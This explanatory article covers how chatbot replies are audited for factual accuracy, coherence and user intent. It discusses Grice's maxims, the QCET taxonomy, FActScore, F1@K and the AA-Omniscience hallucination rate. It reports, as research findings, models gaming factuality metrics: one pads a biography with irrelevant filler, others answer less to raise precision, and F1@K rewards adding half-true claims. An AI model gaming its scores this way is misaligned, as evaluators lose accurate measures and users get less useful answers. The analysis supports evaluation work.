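# Judging chatbot replies for factual accuracy, logical coherence and user intent: how the criteria are defined and what they miss

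## What an audit of a chatbot reply measures

A chatbot is a computer program that answers written questions in conversational prose. Most chatbots now run on large language models, which build a reply by predicting, one fragment of text at a time, what is likely to come next. This method favours text that reads well, but it does not guarantee that the text is true or helps the person who asked. Developers, researchers and journalists therefore audit chatbots by checking each reply in a planned sample against stated criteria. The people who check the replies are called auditors or raters.

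Many audits use the same three criteria, though the names vary. Factual accuracy means that a reply's claims are true. Logical coherence means that the claims don't contradict each other and the reasoning follows, both within a reply and across the conversation. User intent is what the user wanted from the exchange, which may differ from the literal request. Auditors can still find it hard to decide which criterion a particular flaw falls under.

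### The parts of an audit

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) is a form on which researchers can record how they ran a human evaluation of a language system. Its questions also serve as a list of the components of an audit.

One part of an audit is the sample, meaning how many replies the auditors see and how those replies are chosen. A script may draw them at random, with or without set proportions, or a researcher may pick them by hand. This choice determines what kind of chatbot use the error rate represents. If someone picks prompts because chatbots tend to get them wrong, the error rate will be high and won't be a good measure of errors in ordinary use.

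The form also has entries for the number of auditors, their expertise, pay and training, and whether the researchers already knew them. The auditors work from a rubric, the written instructions that define the criteria and the scores. The form has separate entries for three things that are easily confused: the name of the criterion, its definition, and the exact question the auditor answers. The auditor answers on a scale, which may be yes or no, five points, or a choice between two replies.

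An audit also needs a rule for combining the auditors' scores, and the choice of rule alone can change the result. Suppose three auditors give a reply 5, 5 and 2 out of 5. The mean is 4 and the median is 5, so the reply looks good by either measure. Another audit might report the lowest score, 2, because one auditor may have caught a problem the other two missed.

A small study from the University of Aveiro in Portugal, *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), had most of these parts in a simple form. In the first of three rounds, the team put ten prompts to four chatbots, and one researcher removed the chatbots' names from the replies. Three others, the evaluators, answered questions such as "Is the information relevant?" on a five-point scale from "Never" to "Always" and explained their scores in writing. Two analysts scored the replies independently before looking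 at the evaluators' work. By the third round, the team had dropped the scale and asked only whether the evaluator had noticed anything wrong, yes or no.

Academics like these run audits to learn about chatbots and sometimes about the auditors. AI developers run them to find out whether one version of a system is better than another. Oliveira and colleagues looked at two developers' schemes when they designed their own. Google's researchers had scored replies for safety, groundedness, informativeness and several other qualities, while OpenAI's SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, has only three labels: correct, incorrect and not attempted. Newsrooms worry about what happens to their reporting when a chatbot retells it. In a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, 45% of replies had at least one significant problem. Fact-checkers present a chatbot with false claims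 already in circulation and count how many it repeats as true.

The design of an audit depends on which of these purposes it serves. A developer who compares two versions every week needs clear labels and a score that is quick to produce, and questions with one short answer provide both. An editor cares about a misquoted minister even if the rest of the reply is fine. Their audits of the same chatbot can disagree without either being wrong.

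### A trip to Japan in mid-May

One prompt from the Aveiro study shows how quickly the criteria run into each other. The user wants to plan a spring trip to Japan and hopes to see the cherry blossoms. Then the dates change, and the trip can only take place in mid-May. LeChat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral, produced a list of suggestions that included three cherry blossom festivals, all of them outside the user's dates. Shortened and reworded, the reply looks like this:

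> Spring is a wonderful time to visit Japan. Your trip could take in three cherry blossom festivals, with food stalls under the trees and lanterns after dark. Leave time for temples and gardens in between. By mid-May most of the blossom will be over, so you will see it only if your dates are flexible.

Something is plainly wrong with this as advice. What kind of error is it?

An auditor who checks each sentence for factual accuracy may find no errors, because the festivals exist and the warning at the end is sound. But including a festival in the user's mid-May trip implies that it will be on then, which is false. Whether the auditor marks this as a factual error depends on whether the rubric covers what a reply implies as well as what it states.

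Someone judging coherence can compare the second sentence with the last without checking a calendar. A trip built around blossom festivals does not fit with a warning that the blossom will be gone. This judgment can also be disputed, since "could take in" is a suggestion, and a strict logician would find no contradiction between a suggestion and a caveat.

The auditor may instead start from the user, who has fixed dates and one wish. The reply puts its most useful fact last, and the user may have started looking up the festivals before reaching it. The reply also makes that fact conditional on flexible dates, which the user has already ruled out, so this auditor would judge it a decent answer for a traveller whose dates could change.

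Each of these criticisms is defensible, which makes errors hard to count. The same flaw can be recorded as an accuracy error, a coherence error, an intent error, or all three. It can also go unrecorded, as in the Aveiro study, where every evaluator rated the reply relevant. A rubric can assign such a flaw to a category by rule, but only if its author has noticed that the definitions overlap.

### Grice's maxims

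The idea that a remark can fail in several distinct ways predates chatbots, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) observed that people who talk to each other usually share some purpose and expect each other to contribute what that purpose requires at each stage. He called this the cooperative principle and grouped the more specific rules, or maxims, under four headings. Quantity means giving as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. Quality means not saying what one believes to be false or lacks adequate evidence for. Relation has a single maxim, "Be relevant." Manner concerns how something is said, which should be clear, unambiguous, brief and orderly.

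Grice thought the same expectations held outside conversation. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. A cook who needs sugar does not expect to be handed salt, and a cook who is still mixing the ingredients does not expect an oven cloth, though it may be useful later.

Much like the oven cloth, the list of blossom festivals in the Japan reply would be useful at a different time, to a traveller arriving in early April. Grice's account explains why the list misleads even if every sentence is true. He separated what a speaker says from what the speaker implies, and argued that listeners work out the implication by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* repeats one of his examples, in which someone low on gas is told that there is a station around the corner. The driver will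 assume that the station is open, because otherwise there would be no point in mentioning it. A user who finds three festivals in a plan for mid-May will likewise assume that they take place then.

Today's three criteria only partly match Grice's four headings. Factual accuracy comes from Quality, but Grice's first maxim of Quality is about belief, so a person who sincerely repeats a mistake has not broken it, while an auditor who checks facts will still mark the error. User intent covers Relation and most of Quantity. Coherence has no heading of its own. The closest match is "Be orderly", but that maxim governs presentation, and an orderly reply can still contradict itself. Quality arguably covers contradictions, since two contradictory statements cannot both be true, but it does not cover a reply whose statements are all true and whose conclusion does not follow from them.

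Grice wrote that the other maxims seem to apply only once a speaker meets the first maxim of Quality, which is not to say what one believes is false. Some modern rubrics have a similar gate, a criterion that a reply must pass before its other scores count. Grice also saw that maxims can clash, since a speaker may be unable to give the listener enough information without going beyond the evidence. A chatbot that replies "I don't know" avoids the risk of a false answer, but even an accurate reply of this kind can fail the user by telling them very little. *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity* (Khayrallah, 2020) presents an automatic test of whether a dialogue model favors such a generic reply over the informative one in its training data.

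Researchers who turned Grice's maxims into scoring criteria soon changed them. *Language Models in Dialogue* (2024) rewords all four, splits Quality into truthfulness and honesty, and adds benevolence and transparency. *Not What, But How* (2026), a framework for auditing replies, has a yes-or-no label for each of the original four. However, its Quality label covers whether a reply's style seems genuine and reliable, and the framework expressly excludes factual correctness. A reply full of confident falsehoods could therefore pass on Quality, though it would fail under the 2024 scheme.

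The maxim of relation, "Be relevant," has proved the hardest to define. Grice admitted that it hid questions he found exceedingly difficult, such as what kinds of relevance there are and how they shift during a conversation. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2022) accepts that the maxims have some force in every kind of conversation but holds that they are not enough to settle what is appropriate in a particular one. If a rubric's only guidance on intent is "Is the reply relevant?", auditors therefore have to work out for themselves what relevance requires in each conversation.

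### One name, several criteria

In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (2020), Howcroft, Belz and colleagues measured how inconsistently researchers named the qualities they evaluated. They reviewed 578 papers published between 2000 and 2019 at the main conferences on natural language generation, the study of programs that write text. Of these, 165 reported a human evaluation. Those 165 papers used quality criteria 478 times, under 204 different names. When the team grouped the uses by what each evaluation had actually assessed, they found 71 distinct criteria.

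In 279 of the 478 cases, the paper did not define the criterion. In 311, about two thirds, it did not give the question that the raters answered. Readers of those papers see a score and the name of a criterion, but have to guess what the score measures.

Howcroft's team reached its count of 71 criteria by interpreting incomplete reports, and in trials the annotators agreed only weakly on which criterion a given paper had used. Another team might have counted 60 or 90. The mismatch between the criteria's names and their meanings does not depend on the exact count. Papers used "fluency" for 15 different criteria or combinations of criteria, and "coherence" for eight, including good ordering, appropriateness, and a mixture of fluency and grammar.

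Most of those systems were not chatbots, but the chatbot literature was no more consistent in its criteria. Liang and Li (2021), in *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots*, surveyed 105 papers and found more than 27 criteria. They judged that half of the papers that reported "coherence" had instead assessed relevance, consistency or the ability to keep track of the context. Coherence scores from different audits may therefore not be comparable. The Japan reply does well if "coherence" means staying on the subject, because it never strays from Japan, spring and blossom, but badly if it means that the parts of the advice fit together.

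Two members of Howcroft's team later set out to supply the missing standard. In *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025) added criteria from 120 newer papers to the earlier list and arrived at 111 criteria. Every definition in QCET (Quality Criteria for Evaluation Taxonomy) completes a sentence that begins "A better system...", so it must state what an evaluation treats as an improvement.

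Belz and colleagues open with three papers that all report "fluency". The first barely defines the term, the second defines it as being grammatical and syntactically well formed, and the third requires a text to be both grammatical and logical. Belz and colleagues class these measures as fluency, grammaticality, and grammaticality plus coherence, respectively. A sentence can be grammatical but clumsy or illogical, so a system might improve on one measure and get worse on another. Readers also can't tell from a low score on the combined measure whether the grammar or the logic was at fault.

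Conversely, two evaluations that look nothing alike can share a criterion. In one example from Belz and colleagues, eight people booked flights by talking to a computer system, which logged how long they took. In another, 200 paid participants used search engines to carry out tasks that other people had supplied, and the researchers compared the times. In both, a better system was one that let people finish sooner. Belz and colleagues therefore treat the criterion as one ingredient of an evaluation, alongside the mode (for instance, whether auditors score one system at a time or compare two) and the experimental design.

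### Four frames of reference

The first division in QCET is by frame of reference, meaning what the auditor compares the reply with. There are four frames, and the auditor needs different materials for each.

| Compared with | What the auditor needs | A criterion in QCET | Applied to the Japan reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply itself | Only the reply | Coherence | Do the festivals and the closing warning fit together? |
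| The user's input | The reply and the prompt | Relevance to Input | Does the reply deal with blossom in mid-May? |
| A target answer | The reply and a prepared answer | Similarity to Target Outputs | How close is the reply to an itinerary by a travel expert? |
| Something outside, such as the world or a user | The reply and a way of consulting that outside thing | Factual Truth | Will the festivals be on in mid-May? |

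For two of the three criteria, it is fairly clear what an auditor should check a reply against. Factual accuracy is checked against the world. QCET's entry for Factual Truth defines a better system as one that produces texts with fewer real-world untruths, and a separate entry covers agreement with one chosen source, whether or not that source is right. An auditor can judge coherence from the reply alone if the audit covers a single reply, but also needs the earlier turns if it covers a whole conversation.

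Scores for factual truth and coherence also mean different things. QCET treats Factual Truth as a correctness criterion, so auditors can count untruths, and a reply with none gets the top score. It treats Coherence as a goodness criterion, which means auditors can say that one text is more coherent than another but cannot state in general when a text is as coherent as possible. This helps explain why audits tend to report accuracy as an error rate and coherence as a rating. It also suggests that an average of the two would be hard to interpret. The classification is open to dispute. The 2021 datasheet, co-written by Belz, one of QCET's makers, treated coherence as a property of form and content together, whereas QCET treats it as a property of content alone.

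QCET splits user intent across several criteria. Some can be judged against the prompt alone, such as Relevance to Input and an entry for how completely and accurately a reply answers the question. Others depend on the user. Usefulness for Task/Information Need sits under the external frame, beside User Satisfaction, because the text of a question does not settle what the user will do with the answer. An auditor with only the Japan prompt and the reply can see that mid-May was a fixed condition, but only the traveller could say whether they would be content with gardens or would rather cancel than miss the blossom. Many audits use auditors who are not the users, so what they record under intent is an estimate.

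QCET describes what researchers have measured, without claiming that these are the right things to measure or that auditors can judge them reliably. The taxonomy is still useful for reading other people's audits. When a criterion's name, its definition and the question put to raters disagree, QCET advises going by the question, since that is what the raters answered. For example, one paper it discusses reports "naturalness" but asked its raters whether a native speaker could have produced the sentence. QCET classifies that as Native Speaker Likeness, a narrower criterion.

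In the Aveiro rubric, the question under "Correctness" begins "Is the logic correct", so a high score there is evidence about reasoning but provides little evidence about facts. Facts came under "Groundedness", where evaluators judged whether the answer rested on "true facts or facts explicit in the query". The "or" lets them check an answer against either the world or the query, which can conflict. Suppose a user asks what a certain summit decided, when no such summit took place. A reply that describes the decisions is consistent with the query but false, so an auditor could answer the question either way without misreading it.

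## Factual accuracy: which claims are checked, and against what

The Aveiro question uses "or" to join two properties that auditors need to score separately. Factual accuracy is agreement with the world, while faithfulness is agreement with the text or request the user supplied, whether or not that text is true. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) makes the same distinction. One of its examples concerns an article on the first Ebola vaccine, which the US drug regulator approved in 2019. A summary saying that the regulator rejected the vaccine is unfaithful to the article, and an auditor who knows nothing about vaccines can catch the error by comparing the two texts. Many writers call both kinds of failure "hallucination", so readers can't tell from that word alone what an audit checked.

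Attribution and completeness are also easy to mistake for accuracy. Attribution means a cited source supports the claim beside it. Completeness means the reply covers everything the question calls for.

A reply can pass any one of the four tests and fail the other three, as the replies below to an invented question show. The traveller to Japan pastes in an old leaflet for a blossom festival and asks when it starts and what entry costs. The leaflet gives 25 April and 500 yen, but this year the festival starts on 20 April and costs 800 yen. The chatbot cites a travel blog, which gives 1 May and 1,000 yen.

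| Reply, citing the blog | Accurate | Faithful to the leaflet | Supported by the blog | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It starts on 20 April." | Yes | No | No | No |
| "It starts on 25 April." | No | Yes | No | No |
| "It starts on 1 May." | No | No | Yes | No |
| "It starts on 10 May and entry costs 2,000 yen." | No | No | No | Yes |

The last reply is complete only in that it addresses both parts of the question. If completeness means covering true information, a false reply can't be complete, so a rubric has to define the term.

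Which property matters most depends on the task. The traveller needs the true date to plan the trip. If they had asked for a translation of the leaflet, "25 April" would be right, and silently correcting it would be an error.

A citation is weak evidence of accuracy unless someone checks the source. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) checked biographies by three chatbots against Wikipedia. One of them, PerplexityAI, searched the web and cited sources for 36.0% of the sentences that Wikipedia supported and 37.6% of those that Wikipedia did not support.

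In *Is Our Chatbot Telling Lies?*, Lassche, Overeem and Rastogi (2024) studied the support staff of AFAS, a Dutch software company whose chatbot drafts answers from help documents. From about 500 of the staff's decisions to accept or reject a draft, and a day spent beside an experienced employee, they concluded that a correct answer must be truthful, related to the question and complete. They also noted that an answer with no basis in the documents may still be correct, while one that the documents support may be incorrect because it omits something important.

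Lassche and colleagues then chose to measure only truthfulness, reasoning that completeness hardly matters in an untrue answer and that a customer can always ask a follow-up question. The second reason holds only if the customer notices that something is missing. A traveller who receives a list of blossom festivals without a warning about the dates has no reason to ask for more.

### Checking a reply claim by claim

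A single true-or-false verdict suits a one-line answer but not a biography, where even one sentence can mix supported and unsupported information. Min and colleagues found such mixing in 40% of ChatGPT's sentences. Tone can also sway a rater who gives an overall verdict. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of annotators who prefer a confident but wrong "Sydney" to a bare "Canberra" as the capital of Australia.

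FActScore, the method that Min and colleagues introduced, deals with this by splitting the reply into atomic claims, each a short sentence with one piece of information. The team chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages and asked each chatbot for a biography of each person. Freelancers split the replies into claims, starting from a draft that a language model had made. A second group marked claims that had nothing to do with the prompt as irrelevant and labelled the rest "supported" or "not supported", using English Wikipedia as the evidence. The score for one reply is

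score = supported claims / all claims,

and a chatbot's score is the average over the prompts it did not decline. With 26 to 41 claims in a typical reply, the checking cost about $4 each time.

InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. All three systems are long out of date, but two patterns in the data still matter when designing an audit. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became more obscure, so the choice of subjects can affect the score more than the choice of chatbot. Claims near the end of a reply were also less reliable than those near the beginning, so an auditor who checks only the first few sentences will overestimate accuracy.

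Irrelevant claims also lowered the chatbot's score. The published shares show that the team kept these claims in the total. If the team had left them out, PerplexityAI would have scored about 85%.

Later methods kept the basic sequence and changed individual steps. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ones. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach beyond biographies. It rewrites claims that contain vague references, such as "she won it twice", so that each can be checked on its own, and then discards claims that are not relevant to the prompt. Song and colleagues (2024) objected that this last step discards many verifiable claims. Their method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims and looks at the neighbouring sentences while doing so, which makes the rewriting step unnecessary.

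The auditor first splits the Japan reply into claims, then drops what nobody can check, such as the opinion that spring is a wonderful time to visit and the advice to leave time for temples. Suppose six claims remain: the three festivals exist, they have food stalls, they have lanterns, and most of the blossom is over by mid-May. The auditor searches for evidence for each, finds that all six are true, and records 100%.

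Another auditor might word the first three claims as "this festival takes place during the traveller's dates". All three would then be false, and the same reply would score 50%. Both auditors checked their claims correctly, but their scores differ because they worded the claims differently, a step rarely reported with published scores. Software is also inconsistent at this step. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same replies, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

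### What "not supported" means

FActScore labels claims "not supported" whether the evidence contradicts them or doesn't mention them. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's "not supported" claims. Thirteen contradicted a specific sentence in Wikipedia. Seven were about something Wikipedia didn't mention but probably would have if it were true, such as an actor's role in a well-known film. Five were subjective, three were annotators' errors, one was irrelevant, and in one case Wikipedia was wrong.

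Some newer work therefore uses three labels. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) compares models' explanations of motor races with the timing data and labels each claim supported, contradicted or unverifiable. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) makes a similar distinction when it compares AI-written conclusions with systematic reviews of medical research. The extra label is useful because contradicted and unverifiable claims call for different action. An editor should correct a dosage that the evidence contradicts, but keep looking for evidence if nobody has found support for it.

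The share of claims found to be supported depends heavily on the evidence used to check them. Amatya and colleagues compared five training methods meant to make models more factual. They checked claims in biographies against ten web search results per claim, then against the subject's Wikipedia article. With the switch to Wikipedia, the supported share fell from 35% to 14% for the untrained model, and the ranking of the methods changed. The Wikipedia articles supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web results had supported. This does not show that the other three fifths were untrue, since an encyclopedia article leaves out most of a person's life.

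To check VeriScore's automatic labels, two members of the team labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing its results. Where they agreed with each other, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so its scores are more likely to be too low than too high. An auditor who has time to recheck only some labels should start with the rejections.

### Precision, recall and F1@K

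The supported share of claims is a measure of precision, and precision is easy to raise by saying less. A reply with one safe fact scores 100%. A fair score also needs some measure of recall, meaning how much of the relevant information the reply contains. The difficulty, as *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains in its account of Wei and colleagues' method, is that nobody can list every claim that an ideal long answer should include. Wei and colleagues replaced the list with a number, K, the count of supported claims beyond which a user no longer cares about more. Their combined score is called F1@K:

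P = supported claims / checked claims

R = min(supported claims / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

The last line is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that is low if either of them is low. With K set to 20, two hypothetical replies score as follows.

| Reply | Supported | False | P | R | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Long | 18 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

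The long reply scores well above the short one despite having six times as many errors, because its recall is twice as high and its precision is only a sixth lower.

A little algebra shows how forgiving the formula is. As long as a reply has no more than K supported claims, F1@K simplifies to

F1@K = 2 × supported / (checked + K).

A new true claim adds two to the top of the fraction and one to the bottom, while a new false claim adds only one to the bottom. Extra claims therefore raise the score whenever the share that are true is more than half the current score. The short reply scores 0.60, so a chatbot could raise the reply's score by adding claims of which only 40% were true. Ten such claims would bring the reply to 13 supported and 7 false claims, for a score of 0.65.

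Ranking the long reply higher can make sense for someone who wants a broad overview, because it gives them twice as many facts and they can look up the ones that matter. But that reader doesn't know which six of the 24 claims are false. F1@K also gives every false claim the same weight, so a wrong medication dose counts no more than a wrong middle name, even though the dose may outweigh everything else in the reply.

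The choice of K can also reverse the ranking. The two replies tie at 0.86 when K is 11, but the short one scores higher when K is lower and the long one scores higher when K is higher. K represents how many facts a user wants, yet many evaluations derive it from the data. VeriScore sets K at the median number of claims in the replies under comparison, so a model's score depends partly on which other models are in the test. When Amatya and colleagues calculated scores with values of K from earlier rounds of their own work, ranging from 5 to 29, their untrained model's score on biographies fell from 0.44 to 0.33 with no change in its replies. They also tried adding one more set of replies to the pool, which raised K from 20 to 23, and the comparison's one substantive improvement was no longer statistically significant.

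In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) called K a "semi-arbitrary constant" and dropped it. They report precision and the number of supported claims separately, and measure helpfulness to catch replies that are correct but irrelevant. Separate scores are easier to interpret, though counting true claims still favours padding. Amatya and colleagues retrained a small model with a reward based on Chen's, at first without the relevance term. When asked for a biography of a garden designer named Diego Suarez, the model replied that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers plan gardens and take account of climate and soil. The reply scored 0.93 for factuality and zero for relevance. Including the relevance term in a second run produced much the same behaviour because the term had so little weight.

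Such filler was common under every training method that produced long replies, and VeriScore gave credit for it. VeriScore also counted near-duplicates separately, so a reply could be credited twice for the same fact in slightly different words. When Amatya and colleagues filtered out irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on more varied questions. Those drops are upper limits, since the filter also removed some claims that human readers considered relevant.

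Other recent work tries to bring back the list that K replaced. *Beyond Precision* (2026) retrieves documents on the question, extracts the facts that seem important, and measures how many of them the reply covers. The health study takes its list from the conclusions of each medical review. Unlike K, a list distinguishes between facts. Twenty true sentences about lanterns, food stalls and temple gardens would give the Japan reply full recall at K = 20, even without the warning about mid-May. Any sensible list for that traveller would have the warning at the top. However, the score is only as good as the list, and a list compiled by software from search results may have gaps.

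### Hard cases

Min and colleagues acknowledge that FActScore assumes that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. These assumptions mostly hold for biographies checked against Wikipedia, but not for many of the questions people ask chatbots.

Claims are often hard to check because facts change over time. "The festival starts on 20 April" may be true this year and false next year, so an auditor needs to know the date of the reply and use evidence from the same period. For their second check, Amatya and colleagues used a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, which cannot support true claims about later events. The fairest rule is to judge a claim by the state of the world when the chatbot replied, unless the user asked about another date. Under that rule, an outdated answer is an error even if it was correct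 when the developer trained the model. A claim that gives its date, such as "As of 2023, entry cost 500 yen", would pass, though it may not help the user much.

The evidence on contested claims conflicts. Amatya and colleagues told their human labellers to choose "cannot tell from evidence" in such cases, and later counted that label as unsupported. This penalises a reply that takes a reasonable side, but counting such claims as supported would let a chatbot present one side of a dispute as settled. An auditor can often avoid the problem by checking a claim about the dispute instead, such as "Historians disagree about the cause", which a search can confirm. A reply that states one cause without qualification implies that there is no serious disagreement, which may be false.

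An auditor can drop opinions because they are neither true nor false, but whether a sentence is an opinion can depend on its attribution. PerplexityAI's biography of the actor Chadwick Boseman included a prediction that his achievements would prove as heroic as those of his characters. The words were a journalist's, quoted in Wikipedia, and the chatbot had copied them without the quotation marks. If it had named the journalist, the sentence would have been a factual claim about what someone wrote, and an auditor could have checked it. Dropping opinions also means that a reply can contain any number of them without lowering its accuracy score, including some that a reader might take for facts.

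True statements that mislead are even harder to check. Min and colleagues warn that FActScore may not suit text with intentional or implicit deception. The Japan reply wasn't meant to deceive, but its effect on the traveller is similar. Auditors could write down the implied claim and check it like any other, but they would need a rule about which implications count, or they would find different ones. A workable rule is to include an implication if the user would probably act on it and the reply doesn't clearly withdraw it. Auditors could still disagree about whether a warning in the last sentence withdraws what the second sentence implies about the festivals.

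A reply can be accurate in every detail and still be defective because of what it omits. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England. It begins by stating that she was queen, then describes how she lost her place in the succession, and ends with the humiliation of being declared illegitimate. It never explains how she came to the throne after all. Its precision is high, but it lacks the part a reader would most want. Whether such an omission counts against accuracy depends on the definition, but there is a good reason to record it separately, because an auditor can't prove an omission by checking the reply's sentences and has to judge what the reply should have included.

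Last, a question may contain a false presupposition, something untrue that it takes for granted. Suppose a user asks why Australia moved its capital to Sydney. If the chatbot replies that the government wanted to be near the harbour, the auditor will find the error by checking that claim. But if it replies that Sydney is the country's largest city and has a famous harbour, both claims are true and the user still believes Sydney is the capital. To catch this, the auditor has to add the presupposition to the list of claims whenever the reply accepts it without comment. A reply that explains that the capital is Canberra should count as accurate, even though it doesn't give the reason the user asked for.

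### Scoring an admission of ignorance

That correction is different from an abstention, in which the chatbot declines to answer or admits that it does not know. An abstention contains no claim about the subject, true or false, so the designer of an audit has to decide how to score it. That decision determines when a chatbot can expect a higher score from guessing than from abstaining.

| Scoring rule | Right | Wrong | Abstains | A guess raises the expected score if the chance of being right is above |
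|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Wrong answers cancel right ones | 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| Abstentions earn credit | 2 | −1 | 1 | 67% |

Under plain accuracy, a chatbot loses no points by guessing every time. The values in the last row come from KnowRL, one of the training methods that Amatya and colleagues tested. The right row depends on the purpose, so the best one for a pub quiz would differ from the best one for a pharmacy.

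Many audits avoid deciding how to score abstentions by leaving them out of the calculation, as FActScore does, so a model can improve its score by answering less. FLAME, another method that Amatya and colleagues tested, raised a small model's accuracy on the questions it attempted from 18.1% to 21.5%, but the model declined more often, and the share of all questions it got right fell from 3.4% to 3.2%.

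The opposite choice can distort the score just as much. A third method, FAITH, made the model's replies so short that most contained no checkable claim. On one set of questions, its precision was 10% when those replies counted as zero and 78% when they were excluded. Min and colleagues recommend publishing the abstention rate and the average number of claims next to the score, which would expose both problems.

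### The AA-Omniscience test and its hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that compares AI models, has a widely reported test of guessing. According to *Beyond Confidence* (2026), the original version of the test, AA-Omniscience, has 6,000 questions on business, the humanities and social sciences, science and mathematics, health, law and software engineering. One question is about the year a particular philosopher introduced a certain phrase. The prompt tells models to give only the answer, and that admitting ignorance is better than getting it wrong. The test therefore measures how models behave with explicit permission not to know, which few people give a chatbot.

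Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives three scores. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. The "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions).

The denominator leaves out every question that the model got right. The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer on the questions it fails to answer correctly. It does not measure how often the model is wrong overall, although the name suggests that it does. (Other researchers use the same name differently. For Chaduvula and colleagues, the hallucination rate is the share of replies that a model judge scores below 5 out of 10.)

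Two invented models, each with 100 questions, show how far the two ideas can diverge.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 12 | 8 | 12/20 = 60% | 12/92 = 13% |
| B | 50 | 15 | 35 | 15/50 = 30% | 15/65 = 23% |

Model A is right more often and wrong less often than Model B, so a user has more reason to trust an answer from A. Yet A's hallucination rate is twice as high, because B is better at recognising the limits of its knowledge. That matters to a user whose questions are mostly too hard for either model.

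The published rates for late 2026 vary widely. In October, *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reported 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra still ranked second in accuracy, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

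Fable 5.2 illustrates the problem with the rate. Artificial Analysis lists it with the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. It must therefore have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, and given partial answers or abstained on about 9%. That puts its hallucination rate at around 57%, close to Astra's. The rate places the model with the best overall result among the more frequent guessers, even though it had comparatively few questions left to guess on.

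A high hallucination rate can also go with a large number of errors, as it did a year earlier. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, reported 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate for GPT-5, against 16% and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. That is about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions from GPT-5 and 22 from Haiku. GPT-5 gave more than twice as many correct answers as Haiku, but also more than twice as many wrong ones. The hallucination rate alone would not distinguish GPT-5's case from Fable 5.2's.

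Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. November's 59% doesn't necessarily mean the rate has risen again, because Artificial Analysis revised the test in between. According to its announcement of Intelligence Index v5 (2026), the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, adds new ones and corrects others.

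A low rate doesn't prove that a model knows much either, because a model could reach 0% by declining to answer every question. The third-lowest rate on the current list, 8%, belongs to a small model, LFM3-1.7B.

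## Logical coherence: clear writing, consistency and valid reasoning

An auditor who checks claims one at a time cannot see how they fit together. Every claim may be true although the conclusion does not follow from the rest, and a harmless-looking claim may conflict with something the chatbot told the user ten minutes earlier. Such faults belong under logical coherence, but rubrics use that term for at least four properties:

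- clear organisation, so that a reader can follow the reply easily
- no contradiction between one part of the reply and another
- consistency with the earlier turns of the conversation
- conclusions that follow from the reasons given

### What rubrics count as coherence

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) combines several of these properties into one coherence score from 0 to 4. The dataset contains about 21,000 replies, most of them from chatbots, which Nvidia published with human ratings. The raters' instructions describe a coherent reply as "self consistent in terms of content, style of writing", free of contradictions and repetition, and possible for a human to follow. A reply with a contradiction and a reply with run-on sentences can therefore both score 2. *SAGE* (2025), a method for testing chatbots with simulated users, uses the same scale, but with a model as the judge.

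*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower meaning. Its prompt for a model judge defines coherence as "how well the LLM response is structured and organized". A separate consistency score covers contradictions and changes of style. The judge receives only the reply, so it cannot detect a conflict with the question or an earlier turn.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave crowd workers a list of ten possible errors. One is contradiction, defined by the question "Is the response inconsistent with itself, or does it contradict itself?" A separate error, inconsistency, covers replies that misrepresent the user's request, which is a failure of faithfulness. *OpeNLGauge* (2025), an automatic scoring method, by contrast defines coherence in dialogue as "a meaningful continuation of previous dialogue".

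| Rubric | Clear organisation | No contradiction within the reply | Consistency with earlier turns | Conclusions that follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Unclear at first | Partly |
| Maia Polo and colleagues | Yes | Under another score | No | Partly |
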